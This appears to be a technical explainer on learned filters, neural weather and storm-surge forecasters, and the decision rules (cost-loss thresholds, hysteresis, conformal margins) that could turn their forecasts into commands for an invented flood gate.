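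Mortada, Falcon and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive KalmanNet*, instead added a second recurrent network to estimate the variance. The usual shortcut, multiplying P by (1 − K), is correct only for the ideal gain, which a network may not produce. They therefore used a longer formula that holds for any gain. For a single water level it is:

new variance = (1 − K)² × (old variance + Q) + K² × R

Suppose P is 0.04, R is 0.01 and the network returns a gain of 1. The estimate is then just a copy of the gauge reading. The shortcut gives a variance of zero, as if the gauge were perfect, while the longer formula correctly gives 0.01. The filter calculates the part that depends on the old variance, and the second network estimates the rest, because Q and R are unknown. Both networks train on one penalty:

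penalty = error²/variance + log(variance)

The first term becomes large when the stated variance is too small for the actual error, and the second penalizes variances that are too large. On average, the penalty is lowest when the stated variance equals the mean squared error.

The researchers tested Recursive KalmanNet on a simulated object moving along a line, with sensor noise that switched at random between two levels. They compared each filter's squared errors with its stated variances, using a score that should average 2 because the filter estimates two quantities, position and speed. Recursive KalmanNet scored between 1.9 and 2.2. An earlier learned filter scored between 3.2 and 27, so it understated its errors. A conventional Kalman filter set to the average noise level also scored 2.0, so the second network only restored a property that the conventional filter already had. Recursive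 KalmanNet was more accurate than that conventional filter at four of the five noise settings, with roughly a fifth less squared error, and no different at the fifth.

Falcon, Mortada and colleagues (2025), in a French follow-up also titled *Recursive KalmanNet*, made the sensor noise jump fivefold halfway through each test. They trained one network on the same jump and two others on noise that stayed constant within each sequence. The results below are from five readings after the jump, with the squared error converted here from the paper's decibels.

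| Filter | Squared error, relative to the best possible | Score for stated variance (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter given the true noise levels | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Kalman filter with one fixed noise level | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Network trained on the same jump | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Network trained on two similar constant levels | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Network trained on two very different constant levels | 3.5 | 2.8 |

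Falcon and colleagues conclude that the filter stays accurate under noise that was absent from its training, although its error estimates become less reliable. Their results support the claim about accuracy once the filter has settled, but not during the change. Five readings after the jump, the two networks trained without jumps were less accurate than a conventional filter with a fixed noise level. Five readings take 50 minutes at the gate, where accuracy matters most at the start of a storm.

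### Results on automotive radar

Simulated noise is usually more regular than real noise. In *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based State Estimation*, a group led from Mercedes-Benz (Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2024) trained KalmanNet on 5,003 sequences of radar measurements of vehicles and compared it with an interacting-multiple-model (IMM) filter. An IMM filter runs several Kalman filters side by side, each with a different model of motion. After each reading, it calculates how probable each model is and averages the filters' estimates, weighted by those probabilities. An IMM filter for the gate could use one model for ordinary tides and another for surges.

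The comparison used two drives with precise measurements of the other car's true movement. In the first, that car drove a figure of eight, a standard stress test for tracking filters. In the second, the test vehicle followed it along a road. The table gives the root mean square errors.

| Drive and filter | Position (m) | Velocity (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight, KalmanNet | 1.23 | 2.98 | 17.96 |
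| Figure of eight, IMM | 1.08 | 1.28 | 13.84 |
| Following, KalmanNet | 0.92 | 1.59 | 12.45 |
| Following, IMM | 0.90 | 0.45 | 4.19 |

On the ordinary drive, the position errors were similar, but KalmanNet's velocity error was 3.5 times as large. Velocity corresponds to the rate of rise at the gate, where an error of 0.1 m per hour would grow to 0.6 m if extrapolated over 6 hours. KalmanNet's larger velocity error may be partly due to its training, which penalised only position errors. But the researchers had not tuned the IMM filter, so its results could probably improve too.

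Both filters were poorly calibrated on the figure of eight, where their errors mostly exceeded the 95% bounds implied by their stated variances. The IMM filter still predicted the size of its innovations well for most of the drive, while KalmanNet's innovations were mostly far larger than predicted. The original KalmanNet was never trained to produce variances, so this result is stronger evidence against using its internal values to estimate error than against its position estimates. Mehrfard and colleagues concluded that KalmanNet was not reliable or robust enough for safety-critical use.

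The group later obtained a better result with a redesigned network, described in *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2026). The new network has a separate part for each type of sensor, receives information about the kind of object and its motion, and includes a variance estimate modelled on Recursive KalmanNet. On recordings from Boston and Singapore, its mean error in forward position was 2.13 m, compared with 4.35 m and 6.38 m for two conventional filters. The median error was 0.26 m for both the network and the better conventional filter, so the two were equally accurate in a typical case. The network's advantage came from having fewer or smaller large errors, which would be valuable at a flood gate. However, the researchers had not tuned the conventional filters intensively, and tuning might have removed some of the same errors.

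The error estimates improved as well, though not enough. Position errors should fall inside a 90% range 90% of the time, but across two sets of recordings they did so 56% to 77% of the time for the learned filters tested and 33% to 45% for the conventional ones. A rule that discards readings beyond 3 standard deviations would be unsafe with any of these filters unless engineers first corrected the stated variances.

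### What to test in a learned filter

Engineers can look for these problems before the filter goes into use by taking storms with known water levels, altering the gauge readings in specific ways, and comparing the filter's output with the known levels. Fault-injection campaigns do this systematically for the whole system. The filter needs at least four such tests of its own, and engineers should run the same tests on a well-tuned Kalman filter for comparison.

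The first is a step change, both in the water level and in the noise. For the level, engineers can replay the two-hour gap followed by a correct reading 1.0 m higher, and count how many readings the filter needs to come within 0.1 m of the truth. If the level then stayed constant, a filter with a fixed gain of 0.8 would need 2 readings, and one with a fixed gain of 0.2 would need 11. For the noise, they can increase the waves suddenly, as Falcon and colleagues did. Flight 72 is also a reason to test repeated spikes at many different intervals, including any that match a time limit in the software.

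A stuck sensor is harder to notice. If the gauge repeats 1.50 m while the water rises, the innovations shrink to zero and the 3-standard-deviation rule accepts every reading. KalmanNet's inputs also go to zero, as they would in still water. The fastest rise from 1.50 m leaves only an hour, or six readings, to notice a fault. A conventional check can look for readings that repeat too exactly, since waves normally make a working gauge fluctuate.

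Drift can pass the same checks. A gauge that drifts down by 0.01 m a day produces no suspicious innovation, but after 30 days it reads 0.30 m too low. The Segway result suggests that a network can learn to correct the drift of a familiar instrument. It is weak evidence about a new fault, so the test should include rates and directions of drift that are missing from the training data. Downward drift deserves the most attention because it can lead to a missed closure.

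When readings are missing, engineers must decide what the software feeds to the network. A Kalman filter can skip the correction and keep adding Q, which raises the gain for the next reading. In the earlier example, a Q of 0.03 instead of 0.0027 would have raised P to about 0.37 by the end of the gap. The surge would then have been only 1.6 standard deviations away, and the filter would have moved almost all the way to 2.00 m. A network responds this way only if its designers build that in or train for it. Replacing missing readings with zeros gives the network a sudden false drop in the water level, and repeating the last reading makes the gap look like a stuck gauge. Engineers should therefore test gaps of different lengths during a fast rise and check that the stated variance grows with each missed reading.

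In all four tests, the filter's error in metres is only an intermediate result. Engineers also need to run the altered readings through the forecaster and the rule, and check whether the command to close still comes at least two hours before the water reaches 3.00 m.

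## Neural networks as forecasters

A water level forecast for a gate usually requires two models. A weather model predicts the wind and air pressure, and a surge model calculates how far they will raise the sea. Forecasters then add the tide, which they can calculate years ahead. A neural network can replace either model or both.

### Stepping the state forward

Learned weather models usually train on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a physical model with the observations made at the time. Many use ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Surge models can train on a hindcast, a physical model's simulation of past conditions. Both give a value for every point on a grid, including places that have never had an instrument.

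*AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) explains that the network is trained to predict the state of the atmosphere at one time from its state at the previous one. When it makes a forecast, each prediction becomes the input for the next step. *FLO* (Kristensen, Matuszak and colleagues, 2026) describes Flo, a Norwegian storm surge model that works this way. Flo covers the North Sea, the Norwegian Sea and the Barents Sea with a 4 km grid that has about 436,000 points at sea. It predicts only the part of the water level caused by the weather, not the tide.

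1. The network takes in the current surge height at every grid point, along with the wind, the air pressure, the sea depth and the outline of the land.
2. An encoder condenses this information onto a coarser mesh of about 211,500 points.
3. A processor passes information between mesh points along short and long connections, so that water piling up off Scotland can affect the level off Denmark some hours later.
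4. A decoder turns the result back into a surge height at every grid point, one hour later.

A 6-hour forecast takes six such steps. The network has no built-in laws of motion, but Flo reproduced the speed and height of a surge wave that travelled along the North Sea coast at about 22 metres per second. It had therefore learned at least that regularity from the hindcast.

### Why squared error lowers the peaks

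Training programs often minimise the mean squared error, which causes a problem when the same readings can lead to different outcomes. Suppose that, of all the storms that look alike to the invented station six hours ahead, 70% turn away and peak at 2.60 m, while 30% arrive in full and peak at 3.40 m. The single forecast with the smallest mean squared error is the average:

0.7 × 2.60 m + 0.3 × 3.40 m = 2.84 m

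None of these storms peaks at the forecast level of 2.84 m. The forecast is also below the flood level of 3.00 m, so a rule that compares the two leaves the gate open, even though three in ten such storms flood the town. At the station's prices, leaving the gate open costs an average of 15 units and closing it costs 1. The network produced the forecast that its training rewarded, and more training on the same records would not help.

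An ensemble avoids this by producing many slightly different forecasts. Of 50 forecasts for this storm, about 15 should exceed 3.00 m, from which the station can estimate the chance of a flood at about 30%. Developers can train such a network with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole spread of forecasts with what happened. On average, the score is best when the stated probabilities match the real ones.

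An asymmetric loss keeps the single forecast but penalises underestimates more than overestimates. If the penalty is 0.82 × error² for a forecast that is too low and 0.18 × error² for one that is too high, the best forecast for the same storm is 3.13 m, and the gate closes. The drawback is that training now includes a judgement about costs. If the town later decides that closures are too expensive, engineers have to retrain the network, whereas with an ensemble they can change the probability at which the gate closes.

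### Learned models in operation

ECMWF runs two learned weather models operationally. The first, AIFS Single, went live on 25 February 2025 and, according to ECMWF, produces a 15-day forecast in minutes. ECMWF describes it as the first global data-driven model to enter operational service at an international meteorological centre. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the model is trained on mean squared error and that ECMWF replaced it with version 1.1.0 six months after launch to correct a problem with rain forecasts. The second model, AIFS ENS, is trained with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and produces an ensemble of 51 forecasts. It went live on 1 July 2025 to run alongside the physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025).

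ECMWF moved both models to version 2 on 12 May 2026 and stopped its experimental runs of outside models such as Aurora and GraphCast the same day (ECMWF, 2026). *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the new version also predicts waves. ECMWF has kept its physical model and aims to combine the strengths of the two approaches rather than replace physical modelling, according to its spring 2026 newsletter.

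Neural networks for forecasting storm surges are at an earlier stage. In *Machine learning emulators for predicting storm surges in the North Sea*, Tromp, Zhao and Verlaan (2026) note that warnings traditionally rely on numerical models, and describe their own machine-learned versions as work in progress. Flo's developers have so far tested it only on past weather.

### Flo against its teacher and the gauges

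Kristensen and colleagues trained Flo on the years 1990 to 2005 of NORA-Surge, a numerical hindcast, and used 2006 to 2009 to monitor the training. They then ran it through 2010 to 2018 without a restart, almost 79,000 hourly steps. Flo's typical error against the hindcast grew during the first day or two, then stayed between 2 and 3 cm for the rest of the first 20 days. The error rose slightly over the nine years, with higher peaks, but the run remained stable.

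The researchers also compared both models with readings from 98 tide gauges, after removing the tide. The table gives the root mean square errors in centimetres, including those of a second version of Flo trained on only four years of data.

| Model | All readings | Weather effect above 30 cm | Norwegian gauges, all readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORA-Surge | 12.6 | 16.7 | 8.4 |
| Flo, 16 years of training | 12.4 | 16.6 | 8.1 |
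| Flo, 4 years of training | 13.1 | 17.4 | 9.2 |

Kristensen and colleagues think that smoothing probably explains Flo's slight lead over the model it copied, so the lead does not show that Flo represents surges better. If a model predicts a sharp peak two hours late, the score penalizes it twice, once for the peak it missed and once for the peak that never came. The penalty is smaller for a model that smooths its peaks.

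They also examined Xaver, a storm in December 2013 that caused one of the five highest surges in a century in the German Bight. At the peak, Flo and the numerical model differed by less than 20 cm everywhere. Flo's forecast was lower in most places, as expected after training on squared error. It was higher in the Skagerrak, between Norway and Denmark, where the numerical model often performs poorly, and there Flo matched two Norwegian gauges better than the numerical model did. The result is encouraging for a storm outside the training years, but it is only one storm. At the invented gate, a 20 cm difference is also enough to change a forecast of 3.10 m to 2.90 m.

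The test leaves out the hardest part of the job, because Flo received winds and pressures from a hindcast, and the numerical model supplied the water levels at the edges of the map throughout. In operation, the winds would be forecasts. The force of wind on water grows roughly with the square of the wind speed, so a wind forecast that is 10% too low makes that force about 19% too weak. If the winds came from a model that smooths out extremes, the surge forecast would be too low even if Flo reproduced the physics perfectly.

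### A different loss at New York

Longo, Ficchì and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning Framework for Extreme Storm Surge Modeling*, tested whether an asymmetric loss reduces the smoothing. They trained networks to reproduce a global numerical surge model at a point near the southern tip of Manhattan, using maps of wind, pressure and temperature over the preceding hours. Their loss gives five-sixths of its weight to the 0.82/0.18 penalty from the example above and one-sixth to a term that grows in proportion to the error and penalises overestimates three times as much as underestimates. With errors in metres, the combined loss penalises a 1 m underestimate about 2.6 times as much as a 1 m overestimate. For errors of a few centimetres it penalises overestimates more, which discourages the network from raising every forecast a little.

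Networks trained on squared error had a 14% lower mean squared error, and the best of them was typically off by 4.5 cm. Networks trained on the asymmetric loss did better on extremes, which Longo and colleagues measured by return levels, the heights that the surge exceeds on average once in a given number of years. For periods from 1 to 1,000 years, the asymmetric loss cut the underestimation of these levels by 59% to 97%, and the levels at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 years were less than 4% too low. On simulated weather up to 2050, it also reduced the underestimation of the highest peaks, though in some cases it overshot slightly.

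For a gate, that improvement is worth a somewhat higher mean squared error. However, the comparison was with the numerical model, which has its own errors. Longo and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which that model underestimated the 10-year level by about 10 cm on average at gauges around the world. They also chose the loss weights by trial and error for this one location, so the weights would need to be tuned again for another town.

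### Salinity at the Haringvliet sluices

Steenman and Stolp (2026) trained a recurrent network on measurements to predict how salty the water will be over the next 48 hours outside the sluices that close off the Haringvliet, a Dutch estuary. The predictions help managers decide how much water to let through. This test was more realistic because the network received the forecasts that the managers would have had.

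The network's average error six hours ahead was 620 mg of salt per litre, compared with 2,360 mg for the numerical model in current use. At 48 hours, the network's error was still only 840 mg. Its advantage was greatest while the discharge through the sluices was changing. Steenman and Stolp also produced a range of forecasts by varying the water level and wind speed fed to the network. The range reflects uncertainty in those inputs but not errors in the network, so it could be too narrow in unfamiliar conditions.

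### Average skill and skill at 3.00 m

Most of the results so far are averages over all kinds of weather. For the invented gate, one forecaster could be more accurate on average and another more accurate in a flood. Suppose forecaster A is typically off by 0.05 m in ordinary weather but predicts 0.40 m too low in storms, which make up 1% of its forecasts. Forecaster B is always off by 0.10 m, in either direction. Over a year, A has a root mean square error of 0.06 m and B one of 0.10 m, so A looks better. But when a storm is about to raise the water to 3.20 m, A predicts 2.80 m and the gate stays open, whereas B predicts 3.10 m or 3.30 m and the gate closes.

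Probabilistic forecasts also need to be calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance, for example, happen about 10% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated for ordinary high tides but badly calibrated for floods. Calibration isn't sufficient, because useful forecasts must also vary with the weather. If the water rises above 3.00 m in 1 of every 1,000 forecast periods, a forecast that is always 0.1% is perfectly calibrated but gives no warning of floods.

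Checking calibration at the flood level takes many floods or near-floods. Suppose the station forecast a 10% chance of the water passing 3.00 m on 50 occasions, and it did so on 5 of them. The observed rate matches the forecast, but true rates from about 4% to 21% are also compatible with that result. Collecting even that much evidence at a single gate might take decades.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

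Weather researchers can collect more cases by counting extremes at every grid point on land. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) defines a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can produce many heat records at neighbouring points. The paper compares HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast, with three learned models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and Fuxi.

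Across all weather in 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, but for record-breaking weather HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast length. The same was true in 2018. The learned models also predicted too few records. The further a heat or wind record exceeded the old one, the further their forecasts fell short, as if there were a soft cap near the highest value in the training data. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, concluded in a KIT press release (2026) that physics-based models remain indispensable for the most extreme events.

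Wessel, Spuler and colleagues object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (October 2026) that this comparison mixes two kinds of forecast. Learned models trained on squared error estimate the average outcome, like the 2.84 m above, while HRES calculates one possible outcome, like 2.60 m or 3.40 m. If researchers then look only at cases in which a record occurred, they favour the model that predicts extremes more readily, because they leave out most of its false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They repeated the comparison on cases in which the forecasts exceeded the record and also counted false alarms, and HRES still performed better.

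Wessel and colleagues instead compared two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, with ECMWF's physical ensemble, the IFS, on the record heat of 2022. They also included the IFS after a standard statistical correction. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The improvements and frequencies below are for forecasts 3 days ahead, and the figures for missed records cover forecasts from 12 hours to 5 days ahead.

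| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over the IFS | Records above every forecast in the ensemble | Observed records per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| IFS, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext2 | 24% | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

The last column measures one aspect of calibration and should be close to 1. The IFS scored 1.14 for moderately hot weather (the warmest tenth of past values), so its calibration was much worse for records. If a gate's ensemble had the same fault as the IFS had for records, floods would happen about one and a half times as often as it predicted.

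The learned ensembles' lead depends partly on which data the forecasts are scored against. The table uses the analysis from which HRES starts, which contains 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. Measured against ERA5, the two learned ensembles lost most of their advantage, and the IFS had the better Brier score for records 3 days ahead. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, and the learned ensembles led again, by 7% to 19%. But about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the IFS. This figure is more relevant to a gate, because a gate protects one place, and it is poor for every system tested.

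Another October paper, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, explains much of the disagreement, and the lead researcher of the first study is among its authors. It scored the same single forecasts for 2022 in several ways. When the score covered only observed records, HRES was generally best. A second score also counted false alarms, and on that one HRES did much worse than the learned models at longer range. For a third measure, the researchers first corrected each model's systematic errors, and no model led consistently. The counts for record wind show why:

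| Model | Records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Pangu-Weather | 96% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

HRES predicts about as many wind records as occur, but often at the wrong place or time. Aurora, a learned model from Microsoft, rarely predicts one and is usually right when it does. The score that favoured the learned models penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, whereas at the invented station a miss costs 50 times as much as a closure. If each wind record stood for a flood and each forecast of one triggered a closure, 100 records would cost the town about 3,200 units with HRES and 4,500 with Aurora.

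But that calculation uses each forecast value as issued. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contain roughly similar amounts of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather contains somewhat less. Engineers could therefore catch some of the extremes that Aurora misses by acting on a lower forecast value, but this would cause more false alarms.

The two main studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. Zhang and colleagues give good reason not to compare a flood level directly with a single forecast from a network trained on squared error. Wessel and colleagues show that learned ensembles can outperform a physical one on record heat, even if the networks have difficulty going beyond their training data. But their test covered a single year, did not include wind or surges, and used an older version of the IFS, whose resolution ECMWF has since increased. Whether learned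 ensembles would also do better for a flood gate remains open, because strong winds cause the most dangerous surges.

To settle the question, researchers would have to compare learned and physical ensembles over several years of extreme winds and surges, check the forecasts against wind meters and tide gauges, and score them by the costs of misses and needless closures. They could also retrain a network without the largest storms and see whether it still predicts them, which Wessel and colleagues recommend for extremes in general. Comparisons with HRES alone will matter less because ECMWF merged it with the main run of the physical ensemble in May 2026.

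### How the gate changes its own records

In all these studies, the forecasts could not influence the events they predicted. At a working gate, acting on a forecast can change the water level that engineers later use to judge that forecast.

Suppose the invented station's gauge is on the town side of the gate. With the water at 1.50 m, the network correctly predicts a peak of 3.40 m and the gate starts closing. It finishes two hours later, when the water has reached 2.50 m. The sea outside rises to 3.40 m, but the gauge stays near 2.50 m if little river water arrives. When engineers next retrain the network on the station's records, the training program pairs this storm's wind and pressure with a peak of 2.50 m and treats the correct forecast as 0.90 m too high. After several such storms, the network may learn to predict 2.50 m for severe gales, in which case the gate would stay open during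 the next one and the town would flood.

The records remain accurate for mild weather, when the gate stays open, so the network's average error is of little use for detecting the problem. Needless closures are also hard to count from these records, because if the town-side gauge shows 2.50 m after a closure, the sea may have reached 3.40 m or stopped at 2.60 m.

Leaving closures out of the training data removes the false peaks, but it also removes most of the severe storms, which are the most important training examples. A gauge on the sea side is a better solution, although it should be some distance from the gate, because a closed gate blocks the flow and can change the water level just outside.

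Engineers can also give the network the gate's position as an input. Steenman and Stolp similarly included the discharge through the sluices, so their network can learn how the sluices affect salinity. But this works only if the records contain different settings in similar weather. If the gate has closed in every severe gale, the network cannot separate the gate's effect from the storm's.

A physical model can fill this gap by recalculating each storm with the gate held open, just as simulated storms can add events that never occurred. The recalculated peaks contain the physical model's errors, so engineers should mark them as simulated and compare them with the sea-side gauge wherever the gate has little effect. For every closure, they should also keep the original forecast and the times the gate moved, because nobody can reliably reconstruct these from the water levels.

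## Fixed rules that turn a forecast into an action

In most of the examples so far, the gate closes when the forecast peak reaches the flood level, 3.00 m. That threshold would leave the gate open far too often at the invented station.

### When closing is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the water will pass 3.00 m if the gate stays open. Closing costs 1 unit whatever the sea does. Staying open costs nothing if the water turns in time and 50 units if it does not, so its average cost is 50p. Closing is cheaper when

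50p > 1, that is, when p > 1/50 = 0.02

The station should therefore close whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 2%. Forecasters call this the cost-loss rule, under which an operator acts when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avoid.

Closing the gate may not avoid the whole loss. If the gate shut in time in only nine of ten closures, closing would avoid 45 units on average instead of 50, and the threshold would rise slightly, to 1/45 or 2.2%. If the river is so full that a closure has a 5% chance of flooding the town from behind, also at 50 units, closing costs 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units on average, and the threshold rises much further, to 3.5/50 or 7%. A station with a fixed threshold of 2% would close the gate too readily on such a day, so the rule needs a river forecast as well as a sea forecast.

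The calculation also assumes that the station must close the gate now or not at all, although it gets a new forecast every 10 minutes. Until the water reaches 2.00 m, the station can wait for the next forecast, which is usually a little better, and still close the gate in time, even if the water rises at its fastest rate. Above 2.00 m, waiting may leave too little time to close the gate.

### From a probability to a water level

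A forecaster that returns a single level gives no probability, but engineers can work one out if they know how its errors spread. Suppose the invented station's forecasts are right on average and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.20 m. In a bell curve, 2% of the values lie more than 2.05 standard deviations above the average. The chance of passing 3.00 m therefore reaches 2% at this forecast:

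closing threshold = 3.00 m − 2.05 × 0.20 m = 2.59 m

When the forecast is exactly 2.59 m, 49 of every 50 closures will prove needless. The rule still calls for closing because 50 closures cost as much as the one flood they prevent. A harbour master who has seen the 49 needless closures may still doubt the rule.

The threshold depends heavily on the standard deviation of 0.20 m, which engineers would probably estimate from records of mostly calm weather. The table shows what happens if the standard deviation in storms is 0.40 m.

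| Forecast peak | Flood chance if the error is 0.20 m | Flood chance if the error is 0.40 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2.20 m | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 2.40 m | 0.1% | 7% |
| 2.59 m | 2% | 15% |
| 2.80 m | 16% | 31% |
| 3.00 m | 50% | 50% |

In a storm, the rule would leave the gate open at a forecast just under 2.59 m, when the chance of a flood is about 15%. Leaving it open then costs more than 7 units on average, while closing it costs 1. The right threshold for an error of 0.40 m is 2.18 m, so the rule wrongly leaves the gate open for every storm forecast between 2.18 m and 2.59 m.

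Overestimating the forecast error does less harm each time than underestimating it. If the designers assume 0.40 m when the error is really 0.20 m, each unnecessary closure wastes at most 1 unit. But ordinary high tides may reach 2.18 m quite often, so the waste adds up. It is better to let the assumed error vary with the weather, for example by taking the probability from an ensemble, as long as that probability is calibrated.

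### Keeping the gate from reversing

Suppose five successive forecasts are 2.57, 2.60, 2.58, 2.61 and 2.57 m. Nothing important has changed in those 40 minutes, but a rule with a single threshold at 2.59 m would make the gate wait, close, reopen, close and reopen. A gate that needs two hours to shut would end up about where it started, with 40 minutes less to spare.

Engineers usually prevent this with two thresholds, one for closing and a lower one for reopening. The cost-loss rule justifies the gap, because once the gate is shut, the town has already paid for most of the closure. If each further hour costs 0.1 unit, staying shut is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 0.1/50, or 0.2%. With a forecast error of 0.20 m, that chance corresponds to a forecast of 2.42 m. The gate would close at 2.59 m and reopen only when the forecast fell below 2.42 m. None of the five forecasts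 above is low enough to reopen it.

A sudden change in the forecast can still cross both thresholds. Designers can therefore add a minimum hold time that keeps the gate closed for, say, three hours after the command to close, even if the forecast drops. The hold should apply only to reopening, because if the station also had to wait three hours after opening the gate, it might not close it in time for the second peak of a storm. The hold also needs an exception for days when the river is high.

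With these additions, the same forecast can lead to different commands, depending on whether the gate is open and how long ago it moved. The logic is still fully predictable, but testers have to check sequences of forecasts rather than one forecast at a time.

### Building a margin from past errors

Both the bell curve and its width were assumptions. Conformal prediction avoids assuming a curve by taking the margin directly from past errors. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, describe the usual version, which puts an interval around the forecast. The gate needs only the upper end:

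1. Set aside storms that played no part in training the forecaster, say 99 of them.
2. For each storm, subtract the forecast peak from the observed peak. A positive result means the forecast was too low.
3. Sort the 99 errors from lowest to highest and take the 98th.
4. Add that error to each new forecast to get an upper bound for the peak.

If the 98th error is 0.45 m, the bound reaches 3.00 m at a forecast of 2.55 m, and the gate closes there.

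The guarantee comes from counting the places the next storm's error could take when ranked among the 99 old ones. If the order of the storms carries no information, a condition that statisticians call exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It has a 98% chance of landing in one of the lowest 98, so the peak has at least a 98% chance of staying within the bound. The argument works for any distribution of errors and any forecaster, including a bad neural network, although a bad forecaster gets a wide margin.

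For n past errors and an accepted miss rate α, the error to use is the one ranked (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With α = 0.02, this requires at least 49 storms. With only 48, the required rank is 49, so no recorded error is large enough to guarantee a miss rate of at most 2%. The bound would have to be infinitely high, and the gate would have to close every time.

### What changing weather does to the guarantee

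The 98% is an average over all the occasions on which the station uses the bound. If engineers calculate the margin from every forecast instead of storms alone, 2% of the station's 52,600 forecasts a year, about 1,050, may fall outside it. Storms that make up 1% of the forecasts could then exceed the bound every time, and the 98% guarantee would still hold. Calculating the margin from storms alone fixes this but requires collecting 49 of them.

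Exchangeability is doubtful for weather too. Stocker and colleagues give the example of a margin calculated during a long mild spell. Errors are small in such a spell, so the margin is too narrow when a sudden heatwave begins. In a simulation, they raised the average of a series by one standard deviation of its noise just after calculating the margins. Intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes then contained about 84%. On series whose behaviour stayed the same over time, the ordinary method's intervals contained close to 90% of outcomes, even though each value depended on the one before.

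Dependence alone therefore seems to harm the average less than a change in the weather's behaviour does. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) also notes that the ordinary method often works on dependent data, and tries to explain why. For a gate, though, the average can hide when the failures happen.

Mariya (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*, measured this timing on temperature forecasts for 2,048 areas covering the globe. Mariya calculated the margins from forecasts for 2017 and 2018 and tested them on nearly three years of forecasts from January 2019. Intervals meant to contain 90% of the temperatures contained 89% to 90% of them, but the misses came in runs. For forecasts one day ahead, a miss in an area was followed by another the next day 20% of the time, compared with 11% after Mariya shuffled the days. For forecasts five days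 ahead, the figures were 39% and 11%. Calculating a separate margin for each season only reduced the 39% to 37%.

The forecaster in that comparison was a small neural network whose five-day forecasts were no better than the seasonal average, so some of the runs may be spells of unusual weather it could not predict. But on some days the intervals for ECMWF's physical model also failed over much of the globe at once. The invented station's forecasts are only 10 minutes apart, so if one exceeds its bound in a storm, the next few probably will too, leaving the station little chance to correct the mistake.

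### Margins that adapt

Adaptive conformal inference tries to restore the average by changing the accepted miss rate during operation. After each outcome, the software applies one line of arithmetic:

new rate = old rate + s × (target rate − miss), where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the bound and 0 otherwise

With a target of 0.02 and a step size s of 0.005, a miss lowers the rate from 0.02 to 0.0151, which widens the next margin. Each success raises the rate by only 0.0001, so it takes 49 successes to undo one miss. In the simulation by Stocker and colleagues, this method brought coverage back to about 90% after the shift.

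Its long-run average approaches the target however the weather behaves, but this can take a very long time. With these values, the standard bound guarantees an average within one percentage point of the target only after about 19,700 outcomes. The station produces that many forecasts in 137 days. If engineers updated the margin only after storms, and there were five a year, collecting that many outcomes would take almost 4,000 years. Feedback also arrives late, because a 6-hour forecast takes 6 hours to check, and the station issues 36 more in that time.

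The correction also doesn't depend on the size of the miss. A peak 1 cm above the bound on a calm day widens the next margin as much as a peak 50 cm above it in a flood. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) call this "severity-blindness" in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*. Their version increases the correction in proportion to the harm, which would suit the gate better, although even a strong correction would come only after the flood.

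*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) tested an adaptive threshold in a closed loop. A simulated car had to reach a series of goals while avoiding obstacles, using only camera images. One network drove towards the goals, and another estimated how safe each proposed action was. If the estimate fell below a threshold, a backup policy took over. The paper compared a fixed threshold with one that rose after the safety estimates had proved too optimistic. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each.

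| Controller | Unsafe steps | Steps driven by the backup | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety threshold | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, target miss rate 20% | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, target miss rate 10% | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

With a 20% target, the adaptive threshold cut the unsafe steps by about three quarters and used the backup no more than the fixed threshold did, so the gain must have come from switching at better moments. But both kinds of threshold kept the car from reaching most of its goals, and operators would soon stop using a flood gate that lost four fifths of its usefulness.

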